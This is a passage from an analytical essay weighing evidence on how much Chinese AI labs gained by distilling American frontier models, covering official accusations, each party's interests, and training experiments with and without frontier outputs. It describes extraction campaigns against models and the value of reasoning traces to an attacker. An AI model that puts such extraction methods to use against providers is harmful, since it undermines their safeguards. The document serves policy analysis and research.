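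The joint advisory of 8 September from the NSA, CISA and FBI is more detailed than earlier American accusations, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai allegedly used, and many of the skills they allegedly sought. By mid-2026, for example, Z.ai had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. These details would help an auditor decide where to look, but they are still assertions because the agencies published neither the underlying records nor a count for each lab.

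The lists also mix different kinds of use. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, so training on its answers requires no secret access. MiniMax's entry includes its use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse MiniMax's own software, which is not distillation in itself.

The NSA, CISA and FBI conclude from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. Scale and sophistication don't establish that. A lab might collect billions of tokens because they are cheap and still make most of its progress through reinforcement learning. To support the conclusion, the agencies would have to show how the models perform when trained without the distilled data.

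The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek states in its paper that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that it isn't the full cost of the model, but they don't estimate how much the distilled data would have added.

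In November an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official offered a measurement of its effect.

### How far the evidence goes

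CNAS and Helen Toner reach different judgements from largely the same public evidence. CNAS argues that competitive, technically skilled companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". This suggests that a well-placed observer thinks the dependence is real, though he did not say how large it is.

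A better argument is that a Chinese lab that lost access to Claude might struggle to buy a substitute at home. CNAS points out that China's industry for expert-written data and reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks for training models) is relatively undeveloped. If substitutes are hard to buy, distillation erases more months of the lead. How many more depends on whether the lab could distill from open-weight models instead.

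CNAS overstates the scale, however. It compares the 150 to 400 billion tokens attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. It writes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but a third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set.

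Toner, who doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese labs keep up, recommended that the FBI and the intelligence agencies look for private emails, messages and memos describing the labs' distillation plans. These could come close to what an auditor would want, but the agencies would probably have to classify them to protect their sources, so the public would again receive a conclusion without the evidence.

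Toner also describes an arrangement in which an independent auditor works inside a company's facilities under a confidentiality agreement. She had American labs and the risks of their models in mind, and she regards full training datasets as commercially sensitive. The arrangement would also suit an audit of distillation, because the auditor could publish the names of the teacher models and the share of the training data they generated without releasing the data.

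The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), introduced on 15 April 2026, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously a week later. It would require the government to assess extraction attacks on American models and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). If the published assessments included token counts, dates and the basis for each attribution, other researchers could check the government's claims about access. To assess the effect of extraction on a Chinese model, the government would still need the lab's training records or an experiment that reproduces its methods.

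## What accusers and accused stand to gain

Most of the public evidence about distillation comes from companies and governments that have something to gain from how people interpret it. An American lab asking for tighter chip controls has a better case if distillation has erased many months of America's lead, while a Chinese lab facing sanctions is safer if people think it has erased none.

### The American labs

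A lead of even a few months is valuable to these companies. In Anthropic's latest quarter, more than 80% of revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Cheap Chinese models also push prices down. The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reports that OpenAI decided to cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and that Anthropic abandoned a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. If Washington restricted Chinese models or stopped Chinese labs from distilling, some of this pressure would ease.

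Anthropic defended chip export controls in its accusation of 23 February 2026. It wrote that people had wrongly taken the Chinese labs' rapid progress as proof that the controls don't work, when that progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It did not estimate the effect in months. According to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, Anthropic later asked Congress to declare industrial-scale distillation illegal "to secure our lead". Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This warning gives customers a reason to prefer Claude, whether or not the warning is true.

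The argument for chip controls is strongest if the effect of distillation is neither very small nor very large. The controls look weak if distillation gains a follower nothing, because Chinese labs have then kept up despite them. They also look weak if distillation can replace most of a lab's own computing, because the lab can buy answers instead of chips. Anthropic's phrase "in significant part" falls between these extremes, which suits the argument for controls. Anthropic may still be right, but the phrase is too vague to test.

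The main public statements of 2026 all came close to some decision in Washington:

| Date | Statement | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 23 February | OpenAI, then Anthropic, accuse Chinese labs | In January the administration had eased its review of some chip exports to China |
| 23 April | The White House issues its memorandum on distillation | A day earlier, a House committee had approved several export-control bills and a Senate committee had held a hearing on Chinese theft |
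| 22 July | A White House official accuses Moonshot | The Treasury Secretary threatens sanctions in the same week |
| 27 July | China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations | Washington is reportedly considering curbs on foreign open-weight models |
| 8 and 9 September | Three American agencies accuse six Chinese companies, and the ministry replies | The two governments have agreed to hold talks on AI |

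Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) presents the steps up to April as a coordinated campaign. The timing is weak evidence for that, because Washington debated chips and China almost continuously in 2026, and a step on almost any date would have fallen close to some decision. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI had also been raising the issue privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a year before the administration eased chip exports.

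With investors, however, the labs have an interest in playing down how much distillation erases, because a lead that rivals can copy is worth less. Dario Amodei's remark that DeepSeek's low costs were to be expected served that interest. But in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, before its planned sale of shares, Anthropic warned that differences among advanced models may narrow.

This looks like a weak admission against Anthropic's interest. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Listing a risk does a company little harm, while leaving it out can lead to a lawsuit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a better sign that the audience affects the message. It finds that Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI in the prospectus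 and tries to sound like a normal company.

### The accused labs

A Chinese lab that admitted distilling Claude would be confessing to breaching Anthropic's terms, and it would risk sanctions and lose some of the credit for its own research. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot had commented on Anthropic's accusations by August, according to Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap*, though Moonshot credited Kimi K3 to its own innovations. DeepSeek and Alibaba have also not answered journalists' questions.

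A guilty lab is slightly more likely to stay silent than an innocent one, because Anthropic could answer a false denial by publishing its records. But lawyers might also advise an innocent lab to say nothing. People working at Chinese developers acknowledged that distillation is widespread around the world and that some Chinese companies might use it more aggressively than American ones. Their admission is more useful than the silence because it reflects badly on their own industry, but it isn't about any particular model.

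Sanctions also threaten some labs more than others. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025, so Z.ai has less to lose than Moonshot.

### Beijing's two defences

On 27 July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and amounted to "AI hegemonism". It also claimed that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* calls this the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation about Kimi K3. It notes that the ministry rejected the distillation charge while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

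On 1 August the Communist Party's theoretical magazine, *Qiushi*, defended distillation as a legitimate technical practice, according to AI Under Heaven. Beijing is thus arguing both that the accusations are baseless and that distillation would be acceptable anyway. Defendants often make both arguments, so the second doesn't prove the first false, but it gives Beijing a fallback if somebody proves the accusations. Beijing gained a more direct interest in denial on 8 September, when Washington alleged that the Chinese government knew about the distillation, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026).

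The ministry's main factual argument in July was that Chinese companies release their models very close to the release dates of American frontier models. Release dates are weak evidence of the size of the lead, because a follower can release a model on the same day as a frontier lab and still be far behind, with or without distillation. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, but CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

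The ministry also pointed out that nearly 200 American startups had urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. The startups have an interest too, because they would lose a cheap supplier. Their letter is evidence that the models are useful, but not of how the labs trained them.

### Officials, researchers and policy institutes

The American government needs the harm to look serious enough to justify sanctions, but it also wants to say America is ahead. In the April memorandum, Michael Kratsios served both aims by warning that distillers could release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, as ASIS International reports. An administration that has eased chip exports also has a reason to blame Chinese progress on distillation rather than on its own policy. Kratsios does not seem to have acted on that motive in July, when he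 accused Moonshot of using restricted chips as well as distilling Claude.

Both governments can choose a measure of the AI gap that suits them. An analysis reported in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a record-low gap of 3% and credited the narrowing to DeepSeek and a growing group of Chinese developers.

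A large estimate could hurt researchers who build open models, since Washington is considering a ban or curbs on foreign open-source models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. Nathan Lambert has this interest because he has worked on open models, and he doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs. But he also judged that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough of Claude's text to benefit from it, which he would have had little reason to publish if he only wanted to protect open models.

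Data-labelling companies also have a stake, because they would gain customers if labs could no longer take answers from Claude. In November, someone in the AI data business told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that American defences against distillation might hurt Chinese labs even more than chip restrictions, according to unwire.hk. If this person sells training data, that interest may have influenced the claim.

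Policy institutes mostly rely on other people's evidence. FDD described distillation as a way around chip controls the day after OpenAI sent its memo. Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to Congress in April cited the companies' accusations. An institute that repeats OpenAI's claim adds an interpretation of it but no independent evidence.

### How to weigh an interested witness

A statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, but identifying that interest takes some work. In January 2026, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie told a conference in Beijing that China's gap with the United States might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Z.ai and MiniMax had just raised over $1 billion between them by listing in Hong Kong, and new shareholders were unlikely to welcome his assessment.

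But executives at the same conference blamed a shortage of computing power and American chip controls. A founder who wants more chips or state support gains by sounding behind. Tang was also more confident when he had a product to promote. In June, after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Elon Musk predicted that China would match Anthropic's Fable model by early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) also covers the exchange. In July, Tang argued that security comes from openness, just as Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Z.ai could lose its foreign users under such limits.

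Tang's January remark is therefore modest evidence about the observed gap but no evidence about distillation, because the gap can widen whether distillation is erasing six months of it or none.

Concessions by advocates are more useful here because they don't help the advocates' own case. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but concedes that the gain from any one campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside". Fudan University argues that Americans overestimate the role of distillation, but concedes that it can be a shortcut. It also expects that American restrictions may leave a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data and raise the cost of the last stages of training. If both are right, distillation brings a real gain of unknown size.

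A policy that costs a company money is better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. Anthropic forgoes revenue by keeping Claude from customers in China and from Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors further limits on serving China-linked customers could narrow its market. The policy suggests that Anthropic sincerely believes Chinese access to Claude is harmful. But Anthropic gives national security as its reason, and a fear of cyberattacks would justify the same policy even if nobody had ever distilled Claude. Giving up sales may also earn Anthropic goodwill in Washington.

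A figure for the revenue Anthropic gave up would not settle the matter either, because it would be the company's own estimate of what Chinese customers would have bought. Some of those customers still buy Claude through resellers.

ByteDance's ban on distilling rivals' models is also hard to interpret. AI Under Heaven notes that one outlet attributed it to fear of the White House and another to the founder's belief that copying cannot put a company ahead. Only the second motive is relevant to how useful distillation is.

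A precise claim that others can check deserves more trust than a vague one, because the speaker risks being proved wrong. In July China's ministry said only that "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models. On 9 September it said that American companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. Anyone can look for such reports, and there is at least one. Thinking Machines Lab disclosed that it used data from Kimi K2.5 to begin Inkling's post-training. But this was a brief first step by one company, which falls short of extensive distillation, and Kimi's weights were public.

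Fudan University's main American example is Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor launched in March. It does not fit the claim because Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5's weights rather than its answers.

The most reliable claims are those an opponent could refute if they were false. MiniMax, for example, has records of what it sent to Claude, and could publish them if Anthropic's account of MiniMax's sudden switch to a new Claude model were false. OpenAI and Google can compare their evidence with Anthropic's, but they share its interest in accusing Chinese labs, so their agreement counts for less than an admission from MiniMax would. Anthropic's claim that its unpublished experiments found significant gains is much weaker, because no opponent can inspect the experiments.

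### Motive and the published record

One objection is that an accuser's motives don't show whether the accusation is true. Anthropic may want chip controls and still be right about DeepSeek, because the number of requests DeepSeek sent to Claude does not depend on what Anthropic asks of Congress.

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how commentators answered the February accusation by pointing to Anthropic's own conduct. Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books. That may make its complaint hypocritical, but many of the replies ignored that a hypocritical complaint can still be true.

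Motives matter because the parties choose which of their data to publish. Suppose ten honestly run experiments measure how much time distillation saves, and the results are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 weeks, an average of 4.5. If a frontier lab publishes only the three highest results and a follower lab only the three lowest, readers see averages of 8 weeks and 1 week, even though every published number is true. Readers who know the motives can tell that the first average is probably too high and the second too low, but they can't correct either one without knowing how many results each lab kept back.

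Anthropic wrote in its September report that the cases it shared "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. That is a sensible way to choose warnings for other companies, but it means the distillation campaigns in the report are probably larger or more inventive than average. They are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much a typical Chinese lab takes from Claude.

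American companies also leave out facts that would benefit their rivals. Cursor published a technical report on how it trained Composer 2, but its co-founder acknowledged that the model was built on Kimi only after developers found Kimi's name in a model identifier, according to Fudan University. If they hadn't found it, people might still think Composer 2 was entirely American.

If Anthropic's experiments showed that Claude's answers save a follower many months, publishing them would strengthen its case in Congress, so the fact that it hasn't is a small reason to suspect a less dramatic result. But Chinese labs could also learn from the details which answers are most worth collecting. DeepSeek has a similar reason not to publish tests of its training data, because competitors could learn from them how it builds its models.

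Medical researchers guard against selective publication by registering trials before they know the results. Labs could do the same with distillation experiments. Anthropic could announce which models it will train, what data it will use and which tests it will run, and commit to publishing the results whatever they are. If the results never appeared, outsiders would at least know that an experiment had gone unreported.

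## Training experiments with and without frontier outputs

Registering an experiment in advance helps only if the experiment measures what a model gains from distillation. Measuring that requires a matched ablation, in which researchers train copies of one model identically, except that only some copies learn from a frontier model's outputs.

Labs and universities have published several experiments on training with and without frontier outputs, but each lacks something that matters for the argument about Chinese labs.

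### The full experiment

Researchers fine-tune four copies of one pretrained base model on solutions to the same problems, varying only the source of the solutions. Each version of the training is called an arm, as in a medical trial.

| Arm | Who writes the solutions |
|---|---|
| No outside teacher | The model itself, with a program keeping only the attempts that succeed |
| Open-weight teacher | A public model such as Kimi K3, including its reasoning |
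| Visible answers | Claude or GPT, as a paying customer sees them |
| Full traces | The same Claude or GPT model, with its hidden reasoning included |

All four copies then go through the same reinforcement learning and take the same tests. Suppose the copy with no teacher scores 60, the one trained on answers from Kimi, an open-weight model, scores 66, the one trained on Claude's visible answers scores 68, and the one that also had Claude's reasoning traces scores 69. Claude's visible answers would then add 8 points over having no teacher, but only 2 over using Kimi. If Anthropic blocked every account, a follower that could switch to Kimi would lose those 2 points. Hiding the reasoning traces would keep a follower's score 1 point lower than if it had them.

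Every arm has to train on the same problems because a good set of problems is valuable in itself. If the Claude arm trained on harder problems, a higher score might come from the problems rather than from Claude's solutions.

The choice of base model depends on what the experiment is meant to estimate. A model pretrained on the 2026 web, including its AI-written text, suits an estimate of what blocking accounts would achieve. Estimating the total benefit that followers get from closed models would require a base model pretrained with that text filtered out.

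Compute is harder to equalise, because buying Claude's answers frees chips for reinforcement learning. Researchers should therefore run the experiment twice. In one version, every arm gets the same amount of training, which isolates the quality of the data. In the other, every arm gets the same total budget and may spend whatever it saves, which is closer to a real lab's position.

The researchers should also tune the training settings separately for each arm, because a learning rate that works well for short answers may work badly for long reasoning traces. They should repeat each run a few times with different random seeds. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions alone, so a single run could easily show a false 2-point gain or hide a real one.

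Repeating the experiment with different numbers of Claude's solutions would help researchers interpret the providers' traffic records. If 10,000 solutions bring almost the whole gain, it hardly matters whether Moonshot collected 3 million exchanges or 23 million, but the size of the campaigns matters a great deal if the gain keeps growing up to a million solutions.

Finally, the tests should contain problems that are not in any arm's training data, and cover skills that the solutions don't teach. Otherwise a model that has only learned Claude's way of handling one type of problem could seem to have become more capable in general.

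This experiment is affordable at small scale. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 400 trillion operations a second would take 67 hours, which costs about $200 at $3 an hour. The teacher's text costs far more: 4 billion tokens at $10 per million cost $40,000. Four doses for each of the three teachers, plus one arm without a teacher, make 13 arms, and running each three times makes 39 runs. If reinforcement learning takes 500 chip-hours per run, it adds about $58,000. The whole experiment would cost a little over $100,000, plus the cost of running the open-weight teacher.

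The cost at frontier scale is much less certain. DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, so four arms of that size would have cost about $1.2 million in early 2025. Post-training has grown greatly since then, and CNAS expects training a current Chinese model twice to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Starting every arm from the same base model would at least avoid repeating the cost of pretraining.

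### Students with and without a teacher

In 2023 many developers hoped to copy ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning a small open model on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged the fine-tuned models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But the models had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT, and automatic tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the imitation data barely covered.

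The study is no longer a good guide to how well distillation works, because base models are much stronger now and students trained on reasoning traces learn how to reach an answer as well as how to phrase it. It is still a good reason to distrust human ratings and to test students on unfamiliar tasks.

DeepSeek's R1 paper contains the best-known comparison of training with and without a teacher. DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. Another copy, trained only on R1's solutions, scored 72.6%. The copy trained on R1's solutions also scored 17 points higher on a coding test and 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but less than 3 points higher on MATH-500, where both copies scored above 90%.

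The distilled copy also benefited from reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek had carried it out on R1, a much larger model. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained the distilled models using only supervised fine-tuning on around 800,000 worked solutions. None of them then went through reinforcement learning, which a follower lab would normally do next. The comparison therefore shows that a 32-billion-parameter model does better by copying a strong reasoner than by learning to reason alone. It doesn't show how much of that advantage would remain if both models had kept training.

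Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, did include that missing arm, for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their main comparison gave each student the same mathematics problems for distillation and for reinforcement learning. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been through reinforcement learning, or a 1.5-billion-parameter one for the smallest student. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests, in per cent. The last column subtracts the score for reinforcement learning alone from the score for both together:

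| Student | Base model | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Added by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 | 6.2 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 6.8 |

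Testing a model immediately after distillation can overstate or understate the teacher's contribution to the final model. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, that contribution appeared to be 7 points right after distillation, but it shrank to half a point, which could be chance, once both versions had been through reinforcement learning. For Gemma, distillation alone added about 3 points, but it made the later reinforcement learning so much more effective that the final difference was nearly 7.

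The two models with the lowest starting scores gained the most from the teacher. This is only a hint, because there were just five models from three families, and the families also differ in their pretraining data. Javaheri and colleagues warn that results of reinforcement learning on some Qwen models don't generalise to others. They also matched the problems but not the total compute, so the students that received both kinds of training had more training overall.

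Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in seven of the eight models tested, the reverse of DeepSeek's result. The difference in teachers is a likely reason. R1 was far stronger than the Qwen student that copied it, whereas an 8-billion-parameter student has less to learn from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. If so, the gain from distillation depends on how far the teacher is ahead of the student, and a follower four months behind Claude may gain less than the Qwen student gained from R1.

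Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the exception. It tended to write Python code and then make up the output. This often produced correct answers, so reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no code, and the student scored 84.7% instead of 79.3%.

### Closed teachers and open ones

None of these comparisons tested a closed frontier teacher against an open-weight one on the same modern student. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) come closer in *CoT-Proxy*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on other models' work in AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent completes tasks in simulated apps. The student scored 7% before this training. Learning from the actions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, raised its score to 18%, and adding short summaries of that teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. Training the same student instead on the visible outputs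 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI supplies raised its score to 48%.

By these figures, an open teacher provided about two-thirds of the gain that Luna did (28 points out of 41). The other 13 points are the best published indication of what a closed teacher adds for agent tasks. They may overstate its advantage, because a lab could use a much larger open model than Qwen3.6-27B, or understate it, because Luna is not OpenAI's strongest model. The scores also come from distillation alone, so the 13-point gap might shrink or grow after reinforcement learning.

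Training on Luna's outputs raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 3% to 28%. That is a large gain for a small model, but flagship models scored far above 28% before Luna existed. It is unclear what a model that already solved most of these problems could have learned from Luna's outputs.

The method used to learn from an open teacher also matters. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a technique in which the student model writes its own attempt and the teacher model rates every token. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only feedback on a 5,000-token attempt might be that the final answer was wrong. Rating each token also shows where the attempt went wrong, which Lu says makes much better use of compute. The technique requires the teacher's token probabilities, so it normally works only with open-weight teachers. A fair experiment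 should let the open-weight arm use it, since a lab cut off from Claude could use it too.

Strength may not be the most important quality in a teacher model. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to teach gave student models a better start than reasoning traces from far larger models did. The teacher explains solutions that are already known, so it doesn't have to be able to find them. A follower could build such a teacher itself if it had the solutions. For problems that Claude is the only model able to solve, it would still need solutions from Claude or a human expert.

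People sometimes cite Olmo 3 as evidence of what distillation contributes in a full training pipeline. Epoch AI notes that it outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth of the tokens, and that its developers used distillation. But the developers also changed many other things, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. Since Olmo's training data is public, somebody could measure that contribution by replacing the examples that other models wrote and repeating the post-training.

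### OpenAI's two students

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on what a teacher model's hidden reasoning adds to a student's training. OpenAI fine-tuned two students from the same pretrained model. One learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users can normally see. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The training data covered coding and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI tested how much cyber ability the students acquired.

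After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better. After both students had further training, it was ahead only at the largest amount of compute tested, and the other student did better with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives a more favourable account, reporting that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets" after reinforcement learning. The inference budget is the compute a model may use while answering, for instance by thinking for 50,000 tokens instead of 5,000. The two accounts are compatible, but Asianet Newsable's omits that the advantage reversed at smaller budgets.

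One possible explanation is that a student model trained on complete traces learns to reason at length and runs out of its token budget before it reaches an answer. With a large enough budget, the longer reasoning would help. If this explanation is right, the traces would be more valuable to an attacker prepared to spend heavily on one difficult target than to a company serving millions of cheap requests.

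OpenAI concluded that protecting its reasoning could limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. The result supports this for users with large budgets. The reversal is more believable because it runs somewhat against OpenAI's interest in showing that its hidden reasoning is worth protecting. Neither OKDIARIO nor Asianet Newsable gives the students' scores, so the size of the differences is unclear from their accounts.

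But both students were distilled from OpenAI's model, so the experiment measures only what the exact traces add to the visible answers, like the 1-point difference in the invented example above. Suppose the two students scored 40 and 41, and a third copy trained without an outside teacher would have scored 15. Distillation would then have added about 25 points, though the exact traces added only 1. If the third copy would have scored 39, distillation would have added only 1 or 2 points. The press accounts mention no such copy, nor one with an open-weight teacher.

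Anthropic has not published the experiments behind its claim of significant gains. It also evaluated distillation in an August 2026 risk report, but Javaheri and colleagues list that evaluation among those that tested students immediately after distillation. Their table shows that a score at that stage can differ greatly from the teacher's lasting contribution.

### A start or most of the search?

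The main technical disagreement is about reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects and other sceptics accept that a rival's answers make a good start, but expect most of the improvement to come afterwards, when the model learns from its own attempts. On this view, the hard part is building thousands of varied practice tasks and graders that the model can't fool, which Claude's answers don't provide. Epoch AI agrees that a follower would probably still have to build this system and run the training.

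The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning can't begin without some early successes. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* explains that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because it always shows the model a correct response. If Claude supplies the first successes, the follower may avoid most of the search for correct responses.

A little arithmetic shows when each side is likely to be right. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so it needs at least one success. With a success rate of p and n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

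1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts per task. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, only 1.6% of tasks give it anything to learn from. If a few of Claude's solutions raise its success rate to 5%, that share rises to 56%, a 35-fold increase. But if the model already succeeds 20% of the time, 97% of tasks give it something to learn from, and doubling its success rate to 40% raises the share only to nearly 100%.

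A teacher thus helps most on tasks that the follower's model almost never solves. This fits the results of Javaheri and colleagues, in which the weak Llama and Gemma models gained much more from the teacher than the Qwen models did. It also fits Lambert's observation that distillation helps most in areas where a lab has no training pipeline of its own.

A lab without a teacher model can still improve its own model on tasks it rarely solves. The lab generates many attempts, keeps the few successes and fine-tunes on them. At one success in a thousand and 10,000 tokens per attempt, each success takes 10 million tokens, so collecting one success on each of 10,000 tasks would take 100 billion. The lab could reduce this a lot by starting with easier tasks and moving to harder ones as the model improves. Collecting Claude's answers to the same 10,000 tasks would take perhaps 100 million tokens if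 Claude solved every task on the first attempt.

Javaheri and colleagues also measured how often a student solves a problem at least once in up to 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation did, but distillation did more to increase the number of problems the student could solve at all. Their explanation is that imitation heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to any of the teacher's solutions, so the student spreads probability over many approaches, including some bad ones. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on approaches that already work and may make rare ones rarer. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning was the most accurate on a single attempt, because the student first gained new approaches and then learned to use them reliably.

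The effect of distillation depends on what the teacher's solutions contain. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that when a teacher passed on ways of reasoning but no new knowledge, the student improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest. Reinforcement learning had the same effect. If a follower's model already reasons well, more examples of good reasoning may not help it with the problems where it trails Claude. It would need new knowledge, such as an unfamiliar method in physics.

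The limited evidence from large models mostly favours the sceptics. R1-Zero and Microsoft's model both learned to reason without a teacher's examples. Microsoft AI says it sustained reinforcement learning over thousands of steps, partly by distilling the model from itself. But it had first trained the model on additional science, mathematics and coding text, which may have raised the model's initial success rate enough to make a teacher unnecessary. Neither model was compared with an otherwise identical one that had a teacher.

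Plotting each arm's score against the compute it has used for reinforcement learning could settle the dispute. Suppose the arm that learned from Claude's visible answers reaches a score of 60 after 100,000 chip-hours. If the arm with no teacher gets there after 115,000, Lambert is right that the starting point matters little. If it needs 500,000, learning from Claude's answers saved four-fifths of the reinforcement learning compute. If it levels off at 50 however long it trains, Claude's answers provided something that the follower could not find through its own search.

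I expect the answer to differ between tasks, so the researchers should sort the tasks by the base model's initial success rate before training anything.

The same plot should include the open-weight arm. If that arm also needs only about 100,000 chip-hours, a good start may save four-fifths of the search, while using Claude in particular may add almost nothing. The sceptics would then be wrong about reinforcement learning but right about the effect of closed American models.

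### From small students to a flagship

Nearly all the published results come from student models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Results from small students could overstate or understate how much distillation helps a flagship model, because small models have more to gain from a stronger model's outputs but less capacity to learn from them.

R1's students show the limits on absorption. They all learned from the same teacher, and the smaller ones retained much less. Epoch AI gives these scores, in per cent:

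| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter student came within 5 points of R1, but on GPQA it was 22 points behind. GPQA depends more on scientific knowledge, and a small model has less room to store that knowledge. A flagship model wouldn't have this problem, so experiments with small students may underestimate how much a flagship could learn from Claude about a specialised field.

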